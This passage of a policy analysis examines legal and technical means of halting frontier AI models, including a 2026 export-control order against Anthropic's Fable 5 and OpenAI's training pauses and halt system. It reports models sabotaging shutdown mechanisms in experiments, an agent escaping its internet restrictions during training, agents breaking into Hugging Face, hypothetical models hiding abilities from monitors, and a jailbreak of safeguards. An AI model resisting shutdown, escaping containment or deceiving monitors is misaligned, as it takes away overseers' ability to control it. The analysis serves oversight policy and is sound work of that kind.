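Broadband Breakfast reads the Kill Switch Act as applying only to systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude this model. The text allows a wider reading, because it defines covered technology only by the $100 million cost test, and the developer may already qualify as a company through its older products. Even then, the Secretary would have no covered incident on which to base an order. The model has sped up research as its developer intended, and it has not resisted a shutdown, hurt anyone, concealed anything or pursued a goal of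 its own. Homeland Security could not fix this by rule, because its power to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so the dispute would be about the Secretary's finding of risk. Faster research is not on the bill's list of dangerous conduct. The Secretary would have to show a material risk that using this model will contribute to a disaster in which a model helps with a weapon, attacks computers or evades control. The disaster must involve "a frontier model", but not necessarily this one, so the Secretary could argue that this model is helping to build dangerous successors. A developer would call that speculation, but it could not take the argument to court before a final order. The Secretary could therefore probably impose a stop of up to 45 days.

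The Secretary would also have to hear about the model in time. The largest developers would have an outside assessor with continuing access, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. If research moved at ten times today's pace, those three days would bring a month of progress. The assessor must refer the risk only after concluding that the developer has failed to reduce it to an acceptable level, which the bill defines by weighing the risk against the model's expected benefits. The expected benefits of a tenfold speed-up in research are large, so a cautious assessor might hesitate to make the referral.

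California's recommendations address this case most directly. The cap on recursive self-improvement concerns research by AI itself, so officials would not need to predict a particular disaster. But it applies only if a model designs its successor without human input, so a developer could stay outside the rule by keeping a few people to choose the experiments and approve the results. Officials might then be able to use the emergency power on the ground of a serious risk of losing control, but they would need compelling evidence, and the company might not have refused to do anything.

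The powers now in force would do little. Export controls could remove the developer's foreign staff from the project, which might slow it but would not stop it. In Europe, the developer could invoke the research exemption, and the AI Act's preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Senate's draft covers releases. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar plan might apply, since WLRN reports that the ban's summary includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", but someone would have to prove that a very good AI research assistant meets that description.

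Changing the facts changes which power works best:

| What happens | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal model speeds up research and does nothing else | No | Possibly, with a contestable finding | Possibly, through the cap on self-improvement |
| It also hides an ability from its monitors during ordinary work | Yes, on the wider reading | Only if this points to an impending catastrophe | Yes, if the risk of losing control is serious |
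| It hides the same ability during a structured test | No | As in the row above | As in the row above |
| A released model makes unintended trades that cost $200 million | Yes | Only if much greater harm is impending | Only if a catastrophe is imminent |

The two House bills therefore cover different emergencies. The Kill Switch Act is better suited to a model that has already misbehaved in public, even on a moderate scale, and the FRONTIER Act to a danger that is still inside the company, as long as officials can describe the disaster they fear. Neither bill uses the speed of progress as a trigger, although Anthropic's policy has used it.

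### Objections to a kill switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the Kill Switch Act is the wrong tool. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that OpenAI's system followed its testers' directions and found security flaws along the way. He considers this a real problem but thinks the government would be "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a similar intrusion.

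The timing of the Hugging Face attack supports this objection. Hugging Face ended the attack before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible, so no official could have sent an order to the right company in time. The objection is weaker against the bill's other half, the duty to keep a working means of shutdown. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but had not happened, the missing element was usually technical capacity for AI agents and legal authority for economic and social harms. The exact shares are uncertain because language models did the classification, but the pattern suggests that a law about agents should start with the technical capacity to stop them.

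Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. Any standard carries this risk, but it is greater here because a company can pass by showing only that it can turn a model off, which is no evidence that the model is safe to run. Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, makes a similar point about the British amendment, telling TechRound that by the time someone has to switch a system off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs.

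A third objection concerns competition. Thierer compares AI with commercial drones, where the US demanded years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The comparison fits a licensing system better than it fits this bill, which requires no approval before a release and allows an order only after an incident. But American law does not bind Chinese developers, so an order against the leading American company could still give its foreign rivals time to catch up.

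The disruption to users is easier to foresee. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider backup systems, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. It would not require a backup, so a hospital or bank that relies on one model would still need its own plan. Customers abroad would face the same interruption without a vote on the law. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments are increasingly uneasy about Washington's control over the models they use, and that the State Department had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

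Lieu and Moran reply that both the powers and the dangers already exist. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they note that no law requires developers to be able to intervene when a system misbehaves, and that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, adds that companies that can control their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The release cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though respondents were not asked to weigh the costs that Thierer describes.

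The point about export law is strong because, if the government will stop models anyway, a statute with a stated trigger and a right of appeal is better than an order with neither. But the bill might not have applied to the case that Lieu and Moran cite. Amazon's researchers, not the model, had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had neither killed anyone nor slipped out of control. Without a covered incident, Homeland Security could not have acted under the bill. Officials who still wanted the model withdrawn could have used export law again, because the Kill Switch Act leaves that power in place.

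## The June 2026 order and the safeguards emergency powers need

The export-control order of June 2026 is the only full case so far of a government halting frontier models. It came six weeks before the two House bills appeared, so officials had to act without a law written for the purpose.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. The company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, a source close to it said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Events then moved quickly:

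- June 11, evening: Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or way round Fable 5's safeguards.
- June 12, 1 pm: by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 12, 5:21 pm: Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred all foreign nationals from both models.
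- June 12, about 10 pm: users lost access to Fable 5.
- June 26: Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: Lutnick withdrew the controls.
- July 1: Fable 5 returned worldwide.

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. But a check might not have helped much. The R Street Institute points out that users can easily disguise their location, and that the order did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

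Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed blocked and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved institutions at any time.

### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner both sides trusted had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber skills. In his account, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that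 lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be called minor.

Another official said they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had proof, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that in the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion, and that Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

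Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found a few simple, already known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any bypass. The government had given its evidence only verbally. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

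The two sides disagreed most about whether a small bypass is a sign of a larger one. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says Amazon's technique got into this margin but no further. In thousands of hours of testing before the release, testers had not found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of attacks. An official could reasonably answer that someone who has found one gap may find another.

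Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It says the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI thought highly of both the old and new safeguards. If that is right, the government's specialists did not think the original safeguards had failed. The claim about Chinese access is still open, because officials have published nothing that would let anyone check it.

The two sides even disagree about whether there was a request. A White House official spoke of "begging them for hours", while a person close to Anthropic described only a 90-minute deadline. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thinks the company should have taken the model down at once and argued later, and suspects it would have done so if officials had plainly said an export order was coming. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei only that he was making a "bad decision", which could have meant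 many things.

### Whether the order was lawful

On June 16, Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter, which the department itself did not publish. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without public consultation, and it takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world.

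Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first concerns goods that may reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members from both parties wrote a letter asking whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice requirements in the same section of the law (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

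To reach foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the rule on deemed exports, which applies when a company releases controlled technology or source code to them. It is hard to call using Fable 5 a release, because a user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

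The government's best reply is that enough access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But engineers can also sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the export rules still exclude that version from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests another legal basis. A single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. The House also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many of its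 members thought existing law did not cover it.

The department had its strongest case with employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein warns that some of these employees might be the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign staff had no permission to use the models until June 26, two weeks into the repair.

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the executive needs clear permission from Congress to take such an important power. Legion dropped the case once access returned,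 according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the department can use the same legal theory again with no ruling against it.

### How the response chain performed

Detection and the legal response were both fast. Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the release, though Nolan reports that it is unclear whether the White House had asked them to test the model. Officials sent the order less than a day after Amazon's call, and Anthropic carried it out in under five hours.

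Assessment was the weakest part of the process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that CAISI makes such assessments. But nobody has published an evaluation from before the order, and Anthropic did most of its comparison with other models after taking Fable 5 down.

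The stop held for as long as the government wanted, which was easy because one willing company controlled every copy. Officials improvised how to restore access. Perez gives them some credit for doing it in stages and based on evidence, something that most laws on stopping AI neglect. But they had announced no conditions in advance, and the final letter set none for a future halt. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, adds that the exact terms of those commitments are secret and that the letter promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

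### The case for the order

Defenders of the order can point to its results. Whether or not the model was dangerous, it was offline the same day officials demanded it. Less than three weeks later it was back with a stronger safeguard against Amazon's technique, and Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. A Commerce Department spokesman, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), cited the speed of the work. Kessler thinks the order will also influence other developers, who now know that his bureau can limit a model if they avoid the voluntary review.

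Mowshowitz thinks this particular order was a mistake, but he argues that nobody can now dismiss the idea of such an order as unrealistic. Before it was issued, few people who worry about AI had dared to propose that a government switch off a leading product within hours, despite great economic and political damage. He also warns against assuming that the company will be right next time.

This is persuasive evidence of capacity, but much weaker evidence that the stop prevented any harm, because models that could do the same thing stayed online throughout. The new classifier's extra false alarms can also hurt defenders. Five senators write in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that the company that OpenAI's agents broke into had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model, because American ones refused too many requests.

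### The case that it was arbitrary

The R Street Institute objects that officials acted against one company already out of favour, on a third party's claim and without published criteria or notice. An administration official told Axios that rival models posed no such threat because none had reached Mythos's level. That is a coherent reason to watch Mythos more closely, but it doesn't justify ordering the halt over a demonstration weaker models could match.

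Some critics suspect the June order was retaliation. Months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials also complained to Axios that the company had consulted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat".

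There is also evidence against a link to the earlier dispute. Sacks denied one, Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, and the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that same month. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists another possible cause, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version without White House permission. He doubts that anyone will ever know which explanation is right.

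The public evidence doesn't establish the motive for the order, but it does show that an official with a bad motive could have issued the same order in the same way. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly. But it warns that a president could use such a power to hold back one company while approving a rival in which his family has invested. A public record of the evidence and reasons would make such abuse harder to hide, and would also have helped officials if their case was sound.

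### Deadlines or deference

Constitutional scholars argued about a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the president use strong powers alone for only about a week, while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later extension. The rising thresholds would prevent a president from letting the emergency become normal.

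Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule took the opposite view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that judges should defer to the executive in a crisis because it has better information than judges or legislators, acts faster and can keep secrets. In their view, judges who second-guess the executive slow it down without improving its decisions. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they added that legal limits rarely hold in a crisis and that elections and public opinion are the main restraints on a president.

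The events of June partly support Posner and Vermeule. No court or vote ended the order, but security experts, members of both parties and foreign politicians all objected, and it lasted only 18 days. However, Anthropic is one of the world's most valuable private companies. A small developer without such allies could have waited much longer for relief, and customers like Legion had almost no influence.

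Their claim about information also fits AI less well than terrorism. Officials may know more than anyone else about foreign spies, but the developer usually knows more about the model. In June, officials learned of the flaw from one company and misjudged, or at least never showed, how much it mattered. Deferring to them makes sense on whether a hostile group has gained access, but much less on what a bypass can do.

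The June order also shows why Ackerman wanted deadlines. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic had to negotiate while its best product was offline, and it ended up making promises about future models too, so an emergency over one flaw gave officials lasting influence over later releases. Orders that the executive can renew by itself are not much better than open-ended ones. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, presidents renew emergencies every year by giving notice, and one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

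Ackerman's rising majorities would suit a halt like the one in June, where the developer could repair the safeguards, but would work badly for a danger that couldn't be repaired. A model's abilities don't fade the way the threat after a terrorist attack usually does. After a little over six months, any 21 senators could end a halt even if the model was still as dangerous as on the first day. To keep such a model halted, Congress would have to use those six months to pass an ordinary law.

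### What each safeguard costs in time

Speed and restraint conflict less than this debate suggests, because most safeguards can start working after the stop.

Criteria take months to write, but publishing them in advance means they add no delay during an emergency. The five senators asked for criteria that distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, repairable flaws and abilities that create an unacceptable risk. No list will cover every danger, so a law could also allow orders on unlisted grounds but limit them to a week.

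A separate body could certify the facts. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a full written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if the body missed the deadline. Rasser argues that three days are enough because the reviewers would check one specific claim against tests they had run before the release.

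In June, this sequence would have delayed the stop by about two days. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, a 26-week buffer would shrink to 18 days, and a three-day delay would use up a sixth of it. It would be safer if the order took effect immediately and lapsed after 72 hours unless the body supported it. CAISI could not do this job as it is. It has about 30 staff, and the commerce secretary, whose orders it would have to judge, can fire its head at will.

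Requiring officials to choose the least restrictive measure delays action by a few hours, because they have to compare options. Suppose a full shutdown costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, and a suspected flaw would do $1 billion of damage a day if it is real. A shutdown is better than doing nothing if the chance that the flaw is real is above 5%. But suppose officials could instead have every cybersecurity request sent to a weaker model, which costs $5 million a day and prevents 90% of the damage. Moving from that measure to a full shutdown would cost another $45 million a day to prevent the remaining $100 million of damage, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show why weak evidence can justify a quick partial measure and not a shutdown.

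Court review need not delay a stop either, if the order stays in force while judges consider it. Legion sued on the 11th day and had no ruling by the 18th, so a useful law would give judges a deadline of about a week. Judges could examine secret evidence in private.

Compensation does not delay an emergency stop, but officials may hesitate to order one if the money comes from their own budget. A central fund would avoid this, and it could pay customers as well as developers when the certifying body rejected an order. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts cover short outages and permanent losses but little in between, so an 18-day suspension falls into a gap.

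Equal treatment requires officials to try the same technique on rival models. Such testing takes hours or days: Anthropic had a result for GPT-5.5 on the day of the order, and eventually tried the technique on three rival models and five of its own. If the rivals fail too, officials have to extend the order or explain the difference. One of the rival models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, and no American order could have withdrawn it everywhere, so officials would have reason to ask whether halting one American model achieves anything.

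| Safeguard | Delay before the stop | Time needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None, if officials wrote them in advance | None |
| Certification by a separate body | None if it follows the stop, three days if it comes first | 3 days for a first judgment, 30 for a full finding |
| Least restrictive measure | A few hours | Days or weeks to build a lasting repair |
| Court review | None | About a week |
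| Automatic expiry | None | Staff time for each renewal |
| Compensation | None, unless officials hesitate over the cost | Months |
| Equal treatment | None | Hours or days of testing |

With these safeguards in place, Lutnick could still have sent a letter at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, but the certifying body would have had to support it by the same time on Monday. The order would probably have lapsed at that point, since the government's testers later thought well even of Fable 5's old safeguards, unless officials could show the testers evidence of Chinese access. If it had lapsed, Fable 5's users would have lost three days instead of 18.

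## Carrying out a stop

Anthropic took almost five hours to carry out the June order, although it only had to cut off access to two models on its own servers. Other stops are harder because a dangerous model may be running as thousands of agents in a research cluster, on a cloud company's machines and inside a hospital's software, and no single person controls all of these.

### What can be stopped, and by whom

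A language model produces text, and ordinary software carries out the requests in that text, such as sending an email or running a program. Perez points out that people can therefore stop an AI agent by conventional means. Regardless of what text the model produces, they can revoke its passwords and digital keys, close its accounts or cut its connections.

| What to stop | Who can do it | How fast | What remains |
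|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer | Usually soon after someone decides | Saved copies of the model |
| Internal agents | The developer | Within 35 seconds at OpenAI | Work the agents have already done |
| Public access | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model | Under five hours in June 2026 | The developer's internal use |
| One capability | The developer | Quickly if a filter exists, but weeks if staff must train one | All other uses |
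| A data centre | Its operator | Depends on the site | Copies in other data centres |
| Published or stolen weights | Nobody | Never completely | Every copy |

Control of an AI system is often divided among several companies. If a bank runs an agent on a developer's model in a third company's data centre, the bank can close the agent's accounts, the developer can refuse its requests and the data-centre company can switch off the machines. None of these steps cancels a payment the agent has already made or a task it has scheduled on another system, so someone has to find and undo those separately.

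Switching off a data centre also cuts off every other customer there. A stop function in the chips or servers that run one model would give finer control. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for this in September 2025, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. He warned that current safety software is built on the assumption that people can shut a model down, though he did not claim that they are unable to do so today.

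Telling a model to accept a shutdown does not reliably make it comply. In experiments that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those situations were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%, which is still far too high for a safeguard that depends on the model's cooperation.

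Agents can also obey too readily. One followed orders from a stranger who had taken its owner's display name, shutting itself down, deleting its files and handing over its administrator rights. A stop system therefore has to check who is giving the order.

Once a model's weights are public, officials can ask websites to remove them and cloud companies not to run them, which makes the model harder to get but does not affect copies on private machines. If the weights were stolen, officials may not know whom to ask. Officials can stop a model completely only before its weights are published. For that reason, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr.

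### Smaller measures and the damage from a sudden stop

A full shutdown can cause harm. Perez compares AI systems with chemical plants, where operators who cut the power at the wrong moment can set off the explosion or leak they wanted to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a fixed order under trained staff. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records or updating a power company's software could likewise leave the records or software in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

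Developers have several measures short of a shutdown:

- They can slow the model down. If agents take 1,000 actions an hour and reviewers can check 100, cutting the speed by 90% lets people check every action.
- They can remove groups of users, starting with new or anonymous accounts.
- They can block one skill or tool, as Anthropic does when its classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model.
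- They can move everyone to an older model.

The best measure depends on the source of the danger. Suppose hospitals, utilities and emergency services account for 2% of a model's traffic. If criminals are misusing the model, the developer can cut off all other traffic at once and give these essential services a day to switch to something else. Allowing that extra day would be a poor choice if the model itself might be working against its operators, because even one copy with access to a hospital's systems could do serious damage.

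An older model is useful as a fallback only if it lacks the problem that prompted the stop. In June, switching to an older model would not have helped much, since the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration that had alarmed officials. An older model also needs enough computers to serve the extra users, and customers need to have tested their software with it. Hospitals and other essential services should have a fallback that needs no AI, such as staff who can still do the task by hand.

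Security teams may need the halted model to repair the weakness that led to the halt. The approved American institutions waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. A developer could avoid some of this harm by letting a short list of defenders keep supervised access during a stop, as long as the danger does not come from the model itself.

### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez's study of real incidents is the broadest evidence on whether people manage to stop AI systems. It starts with about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival laboratories coded the entries, each without access to the other's answers. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and decided the hardest cases personally. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

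The 80% in which nobody stopped the system amount to 972 incidents. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

- 76 from companies that withdrew or suspended a system;
- 58 from government agencies;
- 41 from courts;
- 34 from infrastructure providers that cut off a service;
- 32 from a technical stop in the system itself.

Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases a means of stopping was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing:

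| Type of system | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act on their own | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents that act with little supervision | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

For most AI tools, a law giving someone the power to order a stop would therefore fill the more common gap. The opposite result for agents rests on few cases, most of which do not involve the kind of agent that frontier developers build. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents.

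The 80% figure also needs care because the database mainly contains things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevented harm may never appear in it. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete, such as when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. The split between missing law and missing technology is therefore less certain than the exact numbers suggest.

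Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop: a robotaxi drove away from a police officer, and a chatbot kept returning to a political subject after its operators tried to correct it. This offers little reassurance about frontier models, because the median incident in the data dates from 2024, when far fewer capable agents were in use.

Law and company policy have not filled these gaps. Few of the 40 sets of rules contain binding duties to stop, and Perez found in October 2026 that no frontier developer's safety framework provided for halting a model already in operation. By then OpenAI had paused its own research twice, and a month later it announced a central halt system.

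### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI first stopped frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI reported on August 18 that it soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed the jobs one by one. The two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the pause.

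Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order matters because pausing all research also stops the research that might make it safe to resume.

OpenAI introduced a procedure for the next emergency. Automatic monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's own wording is that the teams are "expected to" pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models need to produce their output.

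The procedure failed its first public test. On September 20, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify the writer of a blog post. The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. But Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the run did not stop automatically as planned, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, it should have stopped about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot.

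Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found similar cases that its monitors had underrated. Some alerts treated an agent's failure to find useful information as a sign that it had not got out, even though it had contacted outside services. When monitors underrate an incident, a stop can come too late even if the halt mechanism works.

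OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT kept running and some research continued, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

During the 11-day pause, which ended on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that staff repaired these flaws and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems before training restarted. Finding the flaws was a good use of the pause, but it also suggests that the repairs made after July had left serious weaknesses.

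### What the 35 seconds leave out

On November 9 OpenAI presented Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job from getting more output from a model. Each job receives an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. A person or an automatic monitor can stop the job by cancelling its number, which makes every later request fail.

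Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the maximum delay is 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one again. OpenAI hopes to reduce this delay to zero. The system does not rely on the research job to shut itself down, which is sensible because researchers constantly write and change the job's code.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Under the August procedure, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the whole stop could take an hour and 35 seconds. If 1,000 agents each send a request for output every ten seconds, they send about 3,500 in 35 seconds and 360,000 in an hour. Making the halt instantaneous would therefore prevent far fewer requests than making the decision ten minutes sooner.

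CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process can keep running after the halt without new output from the model. A program that an agent has already started could therefore continue until staff stopped it separately. The mechanism also has little effect on pre-training, which does not involve acting on the model's output. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published an independent test of the system or said how often it has used it.

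Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate tools for withdrawing public models. If Control Room fails, all research jobs lose access to the models. This is a safe default in a laboratory, where a false stop wastes time and money. It would be a bad default for a model that hospitals depend on, because a fault in the safety system could cut off every hospital at once.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release it considers unsafe. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported in November 2025 that the panel had four members and that Kolter declined to say whether it had ever used this power. A committee can take days to judge a planned release, but a running job needs someone on duty with the authority to stop it without asking the committee.

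### Whether governments are ready

A government that orders a stop needs people, contacts and technical tools as well as a law. To find out which of these are missing, Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from a varied set of crises instead of trying to predict the most likely one, because preparations for a single scenario often fail in a different one. Britain's plans for a flu pandemic, for instance, did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

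Their method has three steps:

1. Planners choose scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations.
2. For every scenario they rate each government capability, meaning an action and its target, such as containing a model or a data centre. They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects.
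3. They rank the capabilities by a rule that suits the government's aims, such as choosing what helps in many crises or what matters most in the worst ones.

In the pilot, the government could rarely use a capability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber scenarios but were less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of those needed.

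If each of those 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work in only 28% of emergencies (0.9¹²). For all 12 to work in 90% of emergencies, each would have to work about 99% of the time. A government can improve its chances by preparing backups, such as making sure both the developer and the data-centre company can halt the same model.

The ranking also depends on whether planners want measures that are broadly useful or ones that can stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most rules but was almost never decisive by itself. Containing a deployed model was needed less often, but it came first, in 32% of scenarios, when the team counted only actions that could stop the crisis. Planners who fund only broadly useful measures could end up with a well-organised response but no way to stop the crisis.

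These numbers illustrate the method but don't measure any government's readiness. The team rated only a fifth of its 65 capabilities, and did so without a panel of outside experts. The result for loss of control is still plausible, because such a crisis could involve the developer, cloud companies and several governments at once.

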